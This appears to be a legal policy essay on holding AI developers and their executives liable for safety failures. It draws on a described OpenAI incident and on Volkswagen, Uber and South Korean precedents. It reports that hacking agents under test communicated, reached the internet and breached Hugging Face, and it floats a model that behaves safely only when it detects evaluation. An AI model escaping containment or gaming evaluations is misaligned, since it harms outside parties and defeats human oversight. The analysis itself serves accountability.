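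California chose the easier target in November when it filed a civil lawsuit against the company, OpenAI. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. It wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue. The state does not have to establish who approved the restart on 7 July for any of this.

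### What each kind of charge would require

For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack, and recklessness would require that somebody saw the risk and took it anyway. The on-call staff knew in June that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's network, but they were not reckless if they sincerely, though wrongly, believed the agents couldn't get out.

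Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts treat people as knowing something if they thought it very probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An executive who told staff not to write down bad test results or report them to senior management might meet this standard, but one who was busy and never asked about the results probably wouldn't.

British safety law requires less. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, if a company commits an offence, a director or manager is also guilty if it happened with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. Consent means knowing about the offence and agreeing to it, and connivance means knowing and looking away. Neglect matters most when many people shared in a decision, because it doesn't require knowledge of the offence. In a 2007 case, the English Court of Appeal said the test is whether the circumstances should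 have prompted the director or manager to check that proper safety procedures were in place.

By that standard, the break-in that responders found in July looks worse for whoever was in charge. A manager who hears that somebody has taken over an internal system during a test of hacking agents should arguably ask whether the agents did it and whether anything similar had happened before. Asking would have brought up the incidents in May and June. However, a prosecutor must first prove that the company committed an offence, and no existing offence fits what happened.

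The responsible corporate officer doctrine doesn't even require proof that an executive failed to ask questions. It comes from two US Supreme Court cases about food and drugs. Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them, and some of its shipments were substandard or wrongly labelled. The jury convicted him but not the company. In 1943 the Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although he had taken no personal part in the shipments.

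John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and signs of them again a few months later. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted, but an earlier warning about another warehouse suggested that his system of delegation wasn't working. The US Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975 because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and it continued. An officer can argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

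An equivalent law for AI would largely solve the many-hands problem, because prosecutors would need to identify who could have stopped the tests but wouldn't have to show what that person knew. OpenAI's executives might argue that they couldn't have prevented the attack because the agents used previously unknown security flaws. Prosecutors would reply that the executives could have kept the tests from running.

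But a chief executive has authority over almost everything a company does, so a conviction on this basis is weak evidence of how much they were to blame. Judges have mostly accepted this because the penalties are light. Park paid $250. Two egg producers, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, were each sentenced to three months in prison after salmonella from their farms made thousands of people ill in 2010. An appeals court upheld the sentences although the government had no evidence that they knew the eggs were contaminated. A legislature that wanted twenty-year sentences would almost certainly have to require proof of a guilty mind.

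Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, establish in advance who is responsible. When Ofcom demands information from an internet company, it can make the company name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure that it complies. If the company ignores the demand or lies, that manager can go to prison for up to two years for failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent this. Naming a manager for one request is simpler than writing a bank's statements of responsibilities, and leaves less room to dispute who was responsible.

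The Act is more cautious about safety itself. Ofcom can order a company to take particular steps to protect children, and a company that disobeys without a reasonable excuse may commit an offence. Its officers may then be liable too, if the offence involved their consent, connivance or neglect. The order replaces the vague question of whether the service was safe enough with the narrow one of whether the company did what the regulator told it to do by the deadline. If an AI regulator had ordered OpenAI on 6 July to keep the tests off until it had explained the break-in, restarting them the next day would have been easy to prosecute. But the regulator would have had to know about the break-in, which OpenAI did not disclose publicly until 21 July.

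### Charging the company with failing to prevent harm

Legislators can also stop looking for the guilty person. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes a new corporate crime based on British law, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit and it can't show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. For AI, prosecutors would have to prove two things:

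- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute;
- the company on trial developed the system and deployed it, which includes using it internally.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe describes this as, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion shifted to the company. Nobody has to attribute a state of mind to the agents or find a manager who had one.

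Slabe prefers this to law professor Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat a company's AI like an employee. American companies are already criminally liable for what employees do in the course of their work and for the company's benefit. But that rule makes a careful company as guilty as a careless one, and a court would have to infer a guilty mind from the AI's pattern of harmful acts.

At a trial, OpenAI could cite its barriers, its alarms and the rebuilt system as precautions, while prosecutors could cite the events of 27 June. Prosecutors could also use OpenAI's statement that the monitoring it now uses, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already had this kind of monitoring in July, but had concentrated it on internal coding rather than research. That makes it difficult to argue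 that the precaution was unavailable, though a jury might still think it reasonable not to have used it everywhere.

The company would also argue that its competitors do the same. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that California was singling OpenAI out over a challenge every major lab had identified. Slabe notes that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed intrusions of their own. If courts judge reasonableness by what competitors do, such an offence would be hardest to prove when the whole industry is careless.

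The proposal has two larger gaps as a way of preventing safety shortcuts. First, it requires harm, so a company that skipped a test without causing any would commit no offence. The damage at Hugging Face was contained and might not have reached the threshold. Second, it does not make the chief executive a defendant. Slabe argues that a company's conviction would damage its officers' careers and reputations, but that depends on somebody being willing to dismiss them, which is doubtful at a founder-controlled company. Legislators could add a clause making officers liable for a company's offence if it involved their consent, connivance or neglect. The company's conviction would establish the offence, and the prosecutor could concentrate on one officer's part in it.

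Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, argues instead for "systems intentionality", the theory that a company's intentions can be found in the procedures and habits by which it actually operates. Under this theory, if a developer's release process lets models go out without a required test, and the developer keeps using the process after discovering this, a court can conclude that the developer intends to release untested models, even if no individual formed that intention.

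An Australian case shows what such evidence looks like. In 2015 Captain Cook College, which sold online courses paid for with government loans, dropped two checks that had protected students from unwanted enrolments. Many students ended up owing money for courses they never took. In 2024 Australia's High Court upheld findings that the college had acted unconscionably and that Blake Wills, its acting chief executive for part of the time, was knowingly involved. The case was civil and did not involve AI, but removing a check that you know is useful closely resembles a safety shortcut. Wills was liable because he knew the essential facts, so Bant's theory can establish the company's fault without settling who else is responsible.

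Bant's theory fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering a break-in, without first finding out what the agents had been doing. This may show that its system put speed first, or that the system had a flaw nobody had noticed. The theory is more convincing when something goes wrong a second time.

### Two prosecutions of individuals that failed, and one that worked

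Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX and dealt with the US aviation regulator over what pilots needed to learn about the plane. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, accusing him of hiding a change to the flight-control software that later played a part in two fatal crashes. They had a 2016 message in which he told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

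Fraud requires knowledge, which was a problem for the prosecutors. Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the change and that the government wanted a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him in less than two hours. Juries don't give reasons, but the defence described a classic case of the problem of many hands, in which Forkner talked to the regulator without understanding the software as the engineers did. Prosecutors charged nobody else at Boeing over the crashes.

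The case against Tim Brown, security chief of the software company SolarWinds, never reached a jury. Russian government hackers had hidden malware in the company's software. The SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown in 2023, alleging that they knew of specific weaknesses in the company's security and hadn't told investors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) reports that a judge threw out most of the case in July 2024 but let some fraud claims about the company's security disclosures proceed against Brown.

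The judge rejected some claims, including one that treated poor cybersecurity as a failure of accounting controls. He allowed only the allegation that the company had described its security as better than it was. The SEC then dropped the whole case in November 2025 "in the exercise of its discretion" (SEC, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). No court decided whether Brown had deceived anyone, so the outcome reflects the agency's priorities at least as much as its evidence.

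In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation and concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Hackers had stolen data on 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers in 2016. Uber paid them $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The FTC was already investigating Uber's security, and Sullivan had testified to it days before he learned of the theft, but he didn't tell the agency about the new breach.

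Sullivan argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove he had a duty to disclose the breach, and that the jury should have had to find a "nexus" between his conduct and the investigation. He lost, as Bloomberg Law's *Uber’s Ex-Security Officer Can’t Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025) reported. He then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and its docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) shows that the justices were due to consider his request on 25 June 2026.

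Prosecutors had to show what Sullivan knew, what he hid, and from whom, not that Uber's security was bad or that a better security chief would have kept the hackers out. Documents and colleagues' testimony could establish all three, and the false agreements were good evidence of a guilty mind because people rarely write false documents by accident. A case about poor safety judgement would instead have depended on conflicting expert opinions about what a reasonable person would have done.

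The false slide in the skipped-test case is therefore a better basis for a charge than the missing test, because the question is whether the person who wrote that the safety review was complete knew it was untrue. Florida's civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, which concerns ChatGPT rather than the hacking, takes the same approach. The state accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

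Enforcement based on concealment has a weakness: it doesn't punish executives for risks they take openly. An executive who announces that the company has no time for the test, tells the board the same, and releases the model has hidden nothing. Sullivan's case also doesn't show that concealment charges reach chief executives. Evidence at his trial indicated that Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, knew about the payment to the hackers, but prosecutors didn't charge him.

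### Records that would connect a decision to a person

The easiest remedy is to require a named person to sign an approval form listing every unresolved warning before anyone starts or restarts a dangerous test. Under such a rule, investigators would know who restarted OpenAI's tests on 7 July and which warnings that person had been given. The list matters more than the signature, because a manager who signs a form that lists no warnings can still say that nobody mentioned the message board.

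A safety case would help with the warnings themselves. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long had to produce one. It has to state its assumptions, which for OpenAI's tests would surely have included that agents couldn't communicate with each other or reach the internet. The team that saw both happen in May would then have seen the safety case fail, and whoever owned it would have had to fix it or knowingly carry on without one.

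Companies could also keep a dissent log, which records each objection, who received it and how they answered. The log would prove that the chief executive read the head of safety's email, and would also protect the head of safety. When the states requested complaints and recommendations about safeguards from OpenAI, they were in effect requesting its dissent log, if it has one.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that would make a repeat of the June incident much easier to judge. When a severe alert comes in, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A person who let a test continue past that limit without ruling out a real problem would be breaking a written rule, and a prosecutor could prove it by showing how long the test ran after the alert.

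All these records depend on people writing honestly. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared during the case that the SEC would "weaponize" candid internal risk assessments. The law could reduce the temptation to write nothing by making a missing record a separate offence. That offence would be simple to prove, and a manager who carelessly kept no record would be no better off than one who kept an honest record.

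### Who should suffer from a missing record

Reversing the burden of proof has a similar effect, because the defendant loses if there is no record. Slabe defends this for companies, arguing that it puts the burden on whoever holds the evidence. The argument is good for OpenAI, which has the logs, the messages and the staff. It is much weaker for a manager who left the company a year ago, can't access the files, and whose former employer may be happy to blame them.

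Suppose jurors think there is a 40% chance that a manager took reasonable steps. Under the ordinary criminal rule they must acquit, because they have a reasonable doubt. If the manager must instead prove on the balance of probabilities that they took reasonable steps, the jurors must convict someone they think may well have done nothing wrong. That is hard to defend when the penalty could be prison. Britain dropped a reversed burden of proof for bankers even though regulators could use it only to fine or ban them.

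Courts have allowed some laws that put the burden of proof on the defendant. The English Court of Appeal accepted one in workplace safety law in 2002, partly because the employer was best placed to know what precautions were practicable and partly because the offence didn't then carry a prison sentence. American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but legislators can make a defendant prove a separate defence.

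A fairer law for AI developers would probably reverse the burden of proof only for the company. An accused individual could be required to point to some evidence of having taken reasonable steps, such as an email or a witness, and the prosecutor would then have to disprove that they took those steps. The accused would need a legal right to search the company's records for such emails, even after being dismissed.

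## Volkswagen: what imprisoning managers did and did not deter

Volkswagen is one of the few large companies where courts have convicted several managers over a technical decision that many people shared. It sold diesel cars with software designed to cheat emissions tests. American and German courts have convicted at least nine people who worked for the group, four of whom are still appealing.

The company and its managers both received heavy punishment, so the case should help compare the two kinds of sanction. But all the punishment came after the fraud, so it can only have deterred later misconduct by carmakers.

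### How the software cheated

In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the United States, where a car could emit no more than 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen's engineers concluded that they couldn't meet this limit with a car that enough people would buy, so they wrote software to recognise the official test.

In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. When Volkswagen's software detected these conditions, it switched on the full exhaust treatment. On the road, it cut the treatment back, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the American limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

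Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by measuring the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Their results, published in May 2014, showed one Volkswagen emitting 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Californian and federal regulators asked Volkswagen for an explanation, and for more than a year the company blamed technical faults. It also recalled cars for a repair that didn't solve the problem. The regulators then threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models. Volkswagen admitted the cheating to the regulators on 3 September 2015, and they announced it on 18 September.

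When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted several decisions that a prosecutor would normally struggle to prove:

- In 2006 some engineers objected to the software. A supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.
- In 2012 engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which wore out parts. They improved the cheat by making the software check the steering wheel.
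- After the researchers published their results, managers agreed to mislead the regulators about the cause.
- In August 2015 about 40 employees deleted documents after a company lawyer hinted that they would soon have to preserve them.

That month, an employee ignored instructions and told a regulator about the cheating.

### The bill for the company and the sentences for its staff

The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025). Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026) reported that more than $20 billion of this went on penalties and compensation in the United States. That is about $34,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars affected there, more than many of them cost new. German authorities also imposed fines of more than €2 billion.

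| Person | Sentence | Judgment | Years from offence to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang, engineer | 40 months in prison and $200,000 | August 2017 | 2 to 11 |
| Oliver Schmidt, former head of the US environmental office | 7 years in prison and $400,000 | December 2017 | 2 |
| Rupert Stadler, chief executive of Audi | 21 months, suspended, and €1.1 million | June 2023 | 5 to 7 |
| Former head of diesel engine development | 4 years and 6 months in prison (under appeal) | May 2025 | At least 10 |
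| Former head of engine electronics | 2 years and 7 months in prison (under appeal) | May 2025 | At least 10 |
| Former development chief of the Volkswagen brand | 15 months, suspended (under appeal) | May 2025 | At least 10 |
| Former department head | 22 months, suspended (under appeal) | May 2025 | At least 10 |
| Martin Winterkorn, chief executive of Volkswagen | None, trial halted | None | More than 11 since the discovery |

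The two longest prison sentences in the table went to people below the top of the company. Schmidt hadn't designed the software, but in 2015 he helped deceive the regulators about it. Liang had worked on it from the start and got less time after pleading guilty early and helping the prosecutors. The same judge sentenced both men, and said at Liang's sentencing that he hoped prison would deter other engineers and executives in the industry.

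Stadler ran Audi, Volkswagen's luxury brand, and confessed in a deal that gave him a suspended sentence instead of prison. The Munich court punished him for failing to stop sales of affected cars after the scandal broke. He said he hadn't known that those cars were rigged, but had recognised that they might be and accepted that. Two engineers convicted with him also received suspended sentences.

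A court in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters, issued the four judgments in May 2025 after a trial of almost four years. That was more than 18 years after the meeting at which the supervisor approved the software. Someone who discounts the future by 10% a year would give a punishment that far away about a sixth of the weight of an immediate one.

A manager in 2006 also had little reason to expect prison. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines had settled similar American allegations for about $1 billion in total, most of which they could spend on cleaner engines and other projects. None of their managers went to jail. The Volkswagen fraud therefore doesn't prove that the threat of prison fails to deter.

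### Who avoided punishment

American prosecutors charged the company and about a dozen people, but American courts sentenced only Liang and Schmidt. Liang lived in California, and police arrested Schmidt at Miami airport in January 2017 on his way home from a holiday. Most of the others were in Germany, whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens to countries outside the EU. Some Volkswagen managers were reportedly advised not to travel to the United States, but staying away is a much smaller sacrifice than spending seven years in prison.

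Winterkorn, whom American prosecutors charged in 2018, was among those who stayed. German prosecutors accuse him of failing to intervene when he found out about the fraud and failing to inform the markets promptly, but not of direct responsibility for it, according to The Irish Times' *Former top VW executive goes on trial over emissions fraud* (2024). Prosecutors say he found out well before September 2015, while he says it was only shortly before, ABC News' *Former Volkswagen boss Winterkorn goes on trial over diesel cars rigged* reported.

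His health has so far prevented an answer. The court separated his case from that of the other four defendants in 2021 because he was having a series of operations, as DW's *'Dieselgate' criminal trial starts for ex-VW boss Winterkorn* (2024) explained. His own trial opened in September 2024, but an accident at his home stopped it within weeks. In July 2025 the judges "provisionally terminated" it, though they called the obstacle temporary and planned further medical reviews (The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025)). In November 2026 it was still unclear whether the trial would resume, and the law presumes him innocent.

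Slow prosecutions make this outcome more likely. Winterkorn was 68 when the scandal broke and 77 when his trial began. Chief executives are usually among the oldest people in a case, and prosecutors often try to convict their subordinates first, so delay protects executives more than engineers.

Prosecutors dropped the fourth Braunschweig case against eight of its eleven original suspects in return for payments. Pforzheimer-Zeitung, citing another newspaper, reports that a former head of Volkswagen's American business avoided a public trial by paying €48,500.

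In 2020 a court dropped market manipulation charges against Volkswagen's then chief executive, Herbert Diess, and its chairman, Hans Dieter Pötsch, after Volkswagen paid €4.5 million for each man. Both denied wrongdoing. Shareholders therefore bore the cost of ending two cases against individuals, in addition to the company's own costs.

A fifth trial opened on 24 November 2026 with six defendants, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026). They are accused of holding senior posts, knowing about the software and not stopping the production and sale of the cars. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselaffäre* reports that the case involves more than nine million vehicles and that the court has scheduled hearings until December 2028. A verdict then would come 13 years after the discovery.

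### What the company recovered from its managers

Volkswagen could also have sued its former executives for much of its loss. In 2021 it settled instead for about €288 million, roughly 1% of the scandal's cost. Directors' insurers were to pay €270 million of this, Winterkorn €11.2 million and Stadler €4.1 million.

Winterkorn reportedly earned about €120 million in total at the company, according to the law firm ADVANT Beiten's *D&O and Dieselgate* (2026), so his payment would take about 9% of those earnings. The proceedings attribute about €300 million of damage to Stadler, 73 times what he agreed to pay, according to Schebitz's *OLG Celle kippt VW-Haftungsvergleich mit Stadler* (2026).

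Shareholders approved the settlements at a meeting with more than 99% of the votes. But the agenda hadn't said that Volkswagen was also giving up its claims against nearly all its other current and former board members, about 170 people according to ADVANT Beiten. That information appeared only in a separate report by management. Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down the approval of the insurance deal for this reason in September 2025, according to the law firm Oppenhoff's *VW must learn its lesson* (2025).

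Volkswagen had defended the small payments by arguing that Winterkorn and Stadler couldn't cover the damage anyway. The judges also found that it hadn't given shareholders enough reliable information about what the two men owned to check this. The court sent that question back to an appeal court in Celle, which in October 2026 declared the shareholders' approval of Stadler's settlement invalid.

Volkswagen tried again in June 2026, asking shareholders to approve a revised insurance deal worth €277.7 million and to confirm Winterkorn's settlement. They agreed, but a group representing small investors sued again. Eleven years after the emissions cheating was discovered, it is still uncertain how much the two former chief executives will pay.

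### Owners with most of the votes

The Porsche and Piëch families, descendants of Ferdinand Porsche, control Volkswagen through a holding company, Porsche SE, which has about 53% of the votes but only about 32% of the capital. The German state of Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen is a major employer, has 20% of the votes, and Qatar has 17%. All other shareholders together have about 10%, so they couldn't remove a director even if they all agreed.

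The families lost a lot of money too, as their holding company's share of a €30 billion loss is about €9.6 billion. They and the other major owners also had the power to respond quickly, and Winterkorn resigned five days after the regulators' announcement.

But his replacement, Matthias Müller, came from inside the group, where he had run the Porsche car brand. Pötsch had been Volkswagen's finance chief during the last years of the fraud and became chairman a few weeks after it came to light. He also took over as head of Porsche SE. The small investors' group argues in its new lawsuit that major shareholders on the supervisory board protect themselves when they accept a cheap settlement, because the deal also gives up claims against them. No court has yet ruled on this argument.

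The same overlap matters in a lawsuit by investors in Porsche SE, the holding company that Winterkorn headed alongside Volkswagen until 2015. According to the law firm CMS (2026), the investors want judges to decide whether Porsche SE must be treated as knowing whatever its managers learned while serving on Volkswagen's management board. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice referred questions in the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

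If outside shareholders had held more votes, they might have forced an earlier investigation or a larger settlement. They probably couldn't have prevented the fraud, since they didn't know about it.

### How carmakers behaved afterwards

The best evidence of better behaviour is the fall in diesel cars' emissions on the road. Germany's environment agency estimated in 2017 that diesel cars in the newest emissions class produced an average of 507 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, over six times the EU limit of 80. Its estimate for cars approved under later rules was about 50.

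Measurements from before and after the summer of 2017 can't show how much of this improvement came from the prison sentences and how much from a new EU test. Liang was sentenced to prison on 25 August 2017, and one week later, on 1 September, the EU began to require that new models pass an emissions test on public roads.

The road test is the more convincing explanation. Emissions fell at manufacturers across Europe, including those whose managers had never been charged. Until 2019, carmakers could keep selling new cars of older designs that didn't have to pass the test, and those cars stayed dirty. Many of them also had software that reduced the exhaust treatment in cold weather. Manufacturers claimed this was legal because it protected the engine, and managers who believed that had little reason to fear jail.

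Volkswagen itself used such software after the scandal. Its update for the cheating cars worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, and average temperatures in Germany are below 15 degrees for much of the year. The German regulator approved the update. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this too was a prohibited device, and that Volkswagen could not justify it if it was active for most of the year.

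American cases make it possible to look at the timing from another direction:

| Company | Allegation or admission | Period affected | US settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler | Devices to defeat emissions tests | Model years 2009–2016 | $1.5 billion with governments |
| Fiat Chrysler | Misleading regulators about diesel vehicles | Model years 2014–2016 | About $300 million in a criminal case |
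| Cummins | Devices in engines for Ram pickup trucks | Model years 2013–2019, with undisclosed software until 2023 | $1.675 billion civil penalty |
| Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group | False emissions data | 2010–2019 | More than $1.6 billion |

Daimler and Fiat Chrysler released their last affected models before any Volkswagen manager had gone to prison. Publicity could explain why they stopped, and so could better testing, since American regulators told all carmakers in September 2015 that they would add unpredictable tests. Prison could explain it only through fear of later prosecutions.

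Cummins and Hino continued after Liang and Schmidt were sentenced. Cummins had also been one of the seven engine makers in the 1998 settlement, so an earlier penalty on the company hadn't prevented the problem from returning either. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing in the later case and said it had found no evidence of bad faith. Both companies had designed many of the engines before 2015, but a manager who took the sentences as a warning could still have checked the engines and stopped sales.

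Audi is the strongest evidence that the sanctions did not work quickly. According to the Munich court, it kept selling affected cars in Europe until early 2018. Audi's chief executive had as much reason to be careful as anyone in the car industry, because by then the parent company had pleaded guilty and paid many billions of dollars, and two of his colleagues were in American prisons.

These cases make it doubtful that two prison sentences changed the whole industry, but they don't prove that prison deterred nobody. An engineer who refused to write a cheating program in 2018 would not appear in court records, and there may have been many such engineers.

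Publicity probably had a larger effect on the market. The economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the scandal reduced American sales of other German brands by about 105,000 cars, worth $5.2 billion. A carmaker could therefore lose sales because of a rival's fraud, which gave the industry a reason to avoid another one. But diesel cars also became less popular, and Volkswagen stopped selling them in the United States, so it had little opportunity to repeat the offence there, regardless of what its managers had learned.

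### The difference between a rigged car and a skipped AI test

An AI developer could commit a fraud very similar to Volkswagen's by training a model to behave safely whenever it detected an evaluation. If staff knew that the model was dangerous at other times and told a regulator that it had passed, prosecutors could use the same kinds of evidence as in the Volkswagen cases: the engineers' instructions, the objections and the false statements.

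Volkswagen's engineers knew from measurements that the cars exceeded a legal limit. The chief executive in the skipped-test case has received a warning but has no test result, and may honestly believe that the model is safe, so a fraud prosecutor would have to rely on the false slide.

Stadler's conviction is closer, because he admitted only to accepting a possibility, which German law can treat as intent. If a country made it a crime to release a model without a required test, a prosecutor there could argue that someone who read the head of safety's email and still released the model had accepted the risk that the release was illegal.

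Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker in the Toyota group, is a closer parallel. In 2023 an independent committee found that its staff had manipulated or falsified safety tests for 64 models, often because development schedules were too tight. The misconduct became more common after 2014 and continued for years after the Volkswagen scandal, though Japanese test engineers may never have thought the Volkswagen sentences were relevant to them. Much of the misconduct consisted of small shortcuts by people who expected the cars to pass, and investigators blamed management for the pressure more than the staff for giving in to it.

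Outsiders would also find it harder to catch an AI developer. The university researchers needed only cars, measuring equipment and a road. Independent testers can examine an AI model after its release, but they usually can't tell which tests the company left out, and they can't examine a model the company uses only internally. There may also be no agreed number that separates a safe result from a dangerous one.

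Speed also matters more for AI, because a developer may replace a model within months, whereas Volkswagen sold affected cars for several years and some are still on the road. If a verdict on an AI model took as long as a 2028 verdict on a 2008 car, nobody would have used the model for almost two decades. The threat to withhold approval for the 2016 cars worked much faster. Volkswagen had misled regulators for more than a year, but it confessed within weeks once it risked having no new diesel cars to sell in America.

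## Studies of whether personal penalties change company behaviour

Volkswagen managers went to prison around the time the EU changed its emissions test, so nobody can say which of the two made diesel cars cleaner. Researchers can learn more by comparing similar people or companies that face different penalties at the same time. Few studies do this, and much of the other evidence comes from asking managers what they fear.

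### South Korea's threat of prison for chief executives

South Korea had 4.31 fatal accidents per 100,000 workers in 2021, about three times the rate in 15 EU countries (Kang 2022, *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*). Its parliament passed the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* in January 2021. If a worker dies because the person in charge of a business neglected certain safety duties, such as providing staff and a budget for safety, that person faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000). A court can also fine the company up to 5 billion won.

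The Act took effect on 27 January 2022 for businesses with 50 or more employees, and two years later for those with 5 to 49. For two years the smaller firms were therefore a comparison group. If the threat of prison works quickly, deaths should have fallen faster in the larger firms. The labour ministry's counts of deaths that it investigated look like this:

| Period | Deaths in larger firms | Deaths in smaller firms | Firms the Act covered |
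|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 248 | 435 | None |
| 2022 | 256 | 388 | Larger |
| 2023 | 244 | 354 | Larger |
| 2024 | 250 | 339 | Both |
| January–September 2025 | 182 | 275 | Both |
| January–September 2026 | 143 | 223 | Both |

Between 2021 and 2023, deaths fell by 19% in smaller firms, which the Act did not yet cover, and by only 2% in larger ones. In 2024, when the Act was extended to smaller firms, their deaths fell by 4% while deaths in larger firms rose slightly. This difference is consistent with the Act reducing deaths, but the fall in smaller firms was only 15 deaths from 354 and could easily be due to chance.

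The comparison is crude because it uses numbers of deaths, not rates, and because the smaller group includes firms with fewer than five employees, which the Act has never covered. Larger firms may also have started to prepare in 2021, when the law passed. Comparing the whole country before and after the Act would be worse, because the death rate had already fallen by 72% since 2000, according to Kang's figures.

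Then in 2026 deaths dropped sharply. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) reports 366 deaths in the first nine months, 20% fewer than a year earlier, with similar falls in larger and smaller firms. The prison terms in the Act hadn't changed, but the government had declared "war" on industrial accidents and stepped up inspections, according to NewsTomato's *3분기 산재 사망 첫 300명대…'역대 최저'* (2026). Construction deaths fell by 60, out of a total fall of 91, so less building work might also explain some of the improvement.

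The Act may have done little at first because so few people go to prison under it. Of 39 executives and managers whose convictions over serious accidents became final in the first half of 2026, one went straight to prison and 36 received suspended sentences, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026). South Korea investigated roughly 300 deaths every six months in the preceding years, so there was about one immediate prison sentence for every 300 deaths. The true ratio is uncertain because cases take years and the Act doesn't apply to every death. But 장 (2026), in *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’*, also found that nine in ten defendants who received a prison term under the Act at first instance had it suspended, including the former head of a bakery company where a worker in her twenties died in 2022.

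The most senior people can be the hardest to convict. Two days after the Act took effect, a Sampyo Industries quarry collapsed. Prosecutors accused the chairman, Jeong Do-won, of approving a dangerous digging method to increase output. Asia Business Daily reports that a court acquitted him in February 2026 for lack of evidence, and the company had a separate chief executive at the time. NARS, the South Korean parliament's research service, had concluded in August 2025 that the law's goals "remain unfulfilled".

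Companies responded with measures they can show to a judge. *중처법에 안전관리자 늘었지만…건설현장 절반은 '겸임'* (정, 2026) reports that construction firms took on more safety staff, about half of whom also hold another job. *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (이데일리, 2026) reports that safety budgets have recently grown faster than research budgets, but for years many firms had spent more on lawyers and compensation after accidents than on preventing them.

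Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, use game theory to show that tougher liability for managers doesn't guarantee fewer accidents, because the result depends on how much control managers have over what workers do. An AI company's chief executive can control whether a model goes on sale, but has much less control over whether every researcher limits an agent's internet access.

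South Korea's legislators now also want larger company penalties. From late April 2027, a business where three or more workers die within a year could have to pay up to 5% of its operating profit, according to *1년간 3인 이상 사망 사업장에 영업이익 5% 과징금…내년 4월 시행* (이, 2026). If deaths fall further after that, it will be even harder to tell how much the threat of prison contributed.

### Bankers' liability in nineteenth-century New England

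The best evidence that personal liability changes how managers run a company comes from comparing American bankers who married at different times. When a bank failed in the 1870s, its shareholders, who normally included the president, could owe creditors more than they had invested. Under the traditional rules of marriage, most of what a wife owned could be used to pay her husband's debts. New England's states changed this with laws that protected wives' property, but only in later marriages. Two bank presidents in the same state could therefore have very different amounts at stake if one had married a few years after the other.

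*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers married after a law that reduced their liability, and so had less to lose, borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had shrunk most, as one would expect if liability was the cause.

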